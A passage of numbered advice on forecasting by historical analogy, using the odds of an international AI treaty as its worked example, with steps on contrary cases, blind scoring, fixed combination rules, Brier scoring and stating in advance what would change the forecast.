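2. **Look for the strongest contrary case.** Someone who thinks Beijing would never accept foreign inspectors should consider the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors visit Chinese sites, and a 1997 agreement that capped Chinese troops near the borders with Russia and three Central Asian countries and allowed inspections. Someone who expects a treaty to hold should consider the secret Soviet germ weapons programme.
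3. **Have somebody else score the cases.** Ideally, the scorers should not know which lesson is at stake, and should read descriptions that stop before the outcome. Two scorers working separately can also show how much depends on judgement. If one of them decides that cruise missiles are a separate technology, that alone changes the second base rate from 10% to 18%.
4. **Fix the rule for combining the cases, then follow it.** The experts in Green and Armstrong's study did worse when they overrode their own analogies. If there is a good reason to depart from the rule, write it down and give both figures.
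5. **State a probability and a date.** Tournament organisers use the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the forecast and what happened, so that 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. A forecast of 24% for an AI treaty would score 0.12 if there is none by 2036 and 1.16 if there is one. Saying 50% would score 0.5 either way. "A treaty is a real possibility" cannot be scored at all.
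6. **Say in advance what would change the forecast.** Formal talks on a cap by 2029 might triple the odds, which would raise 24% to 49%. If nothing has come into force by the end of 2031, the same yearly chance would leave only a 13% probability for the remaining five years.
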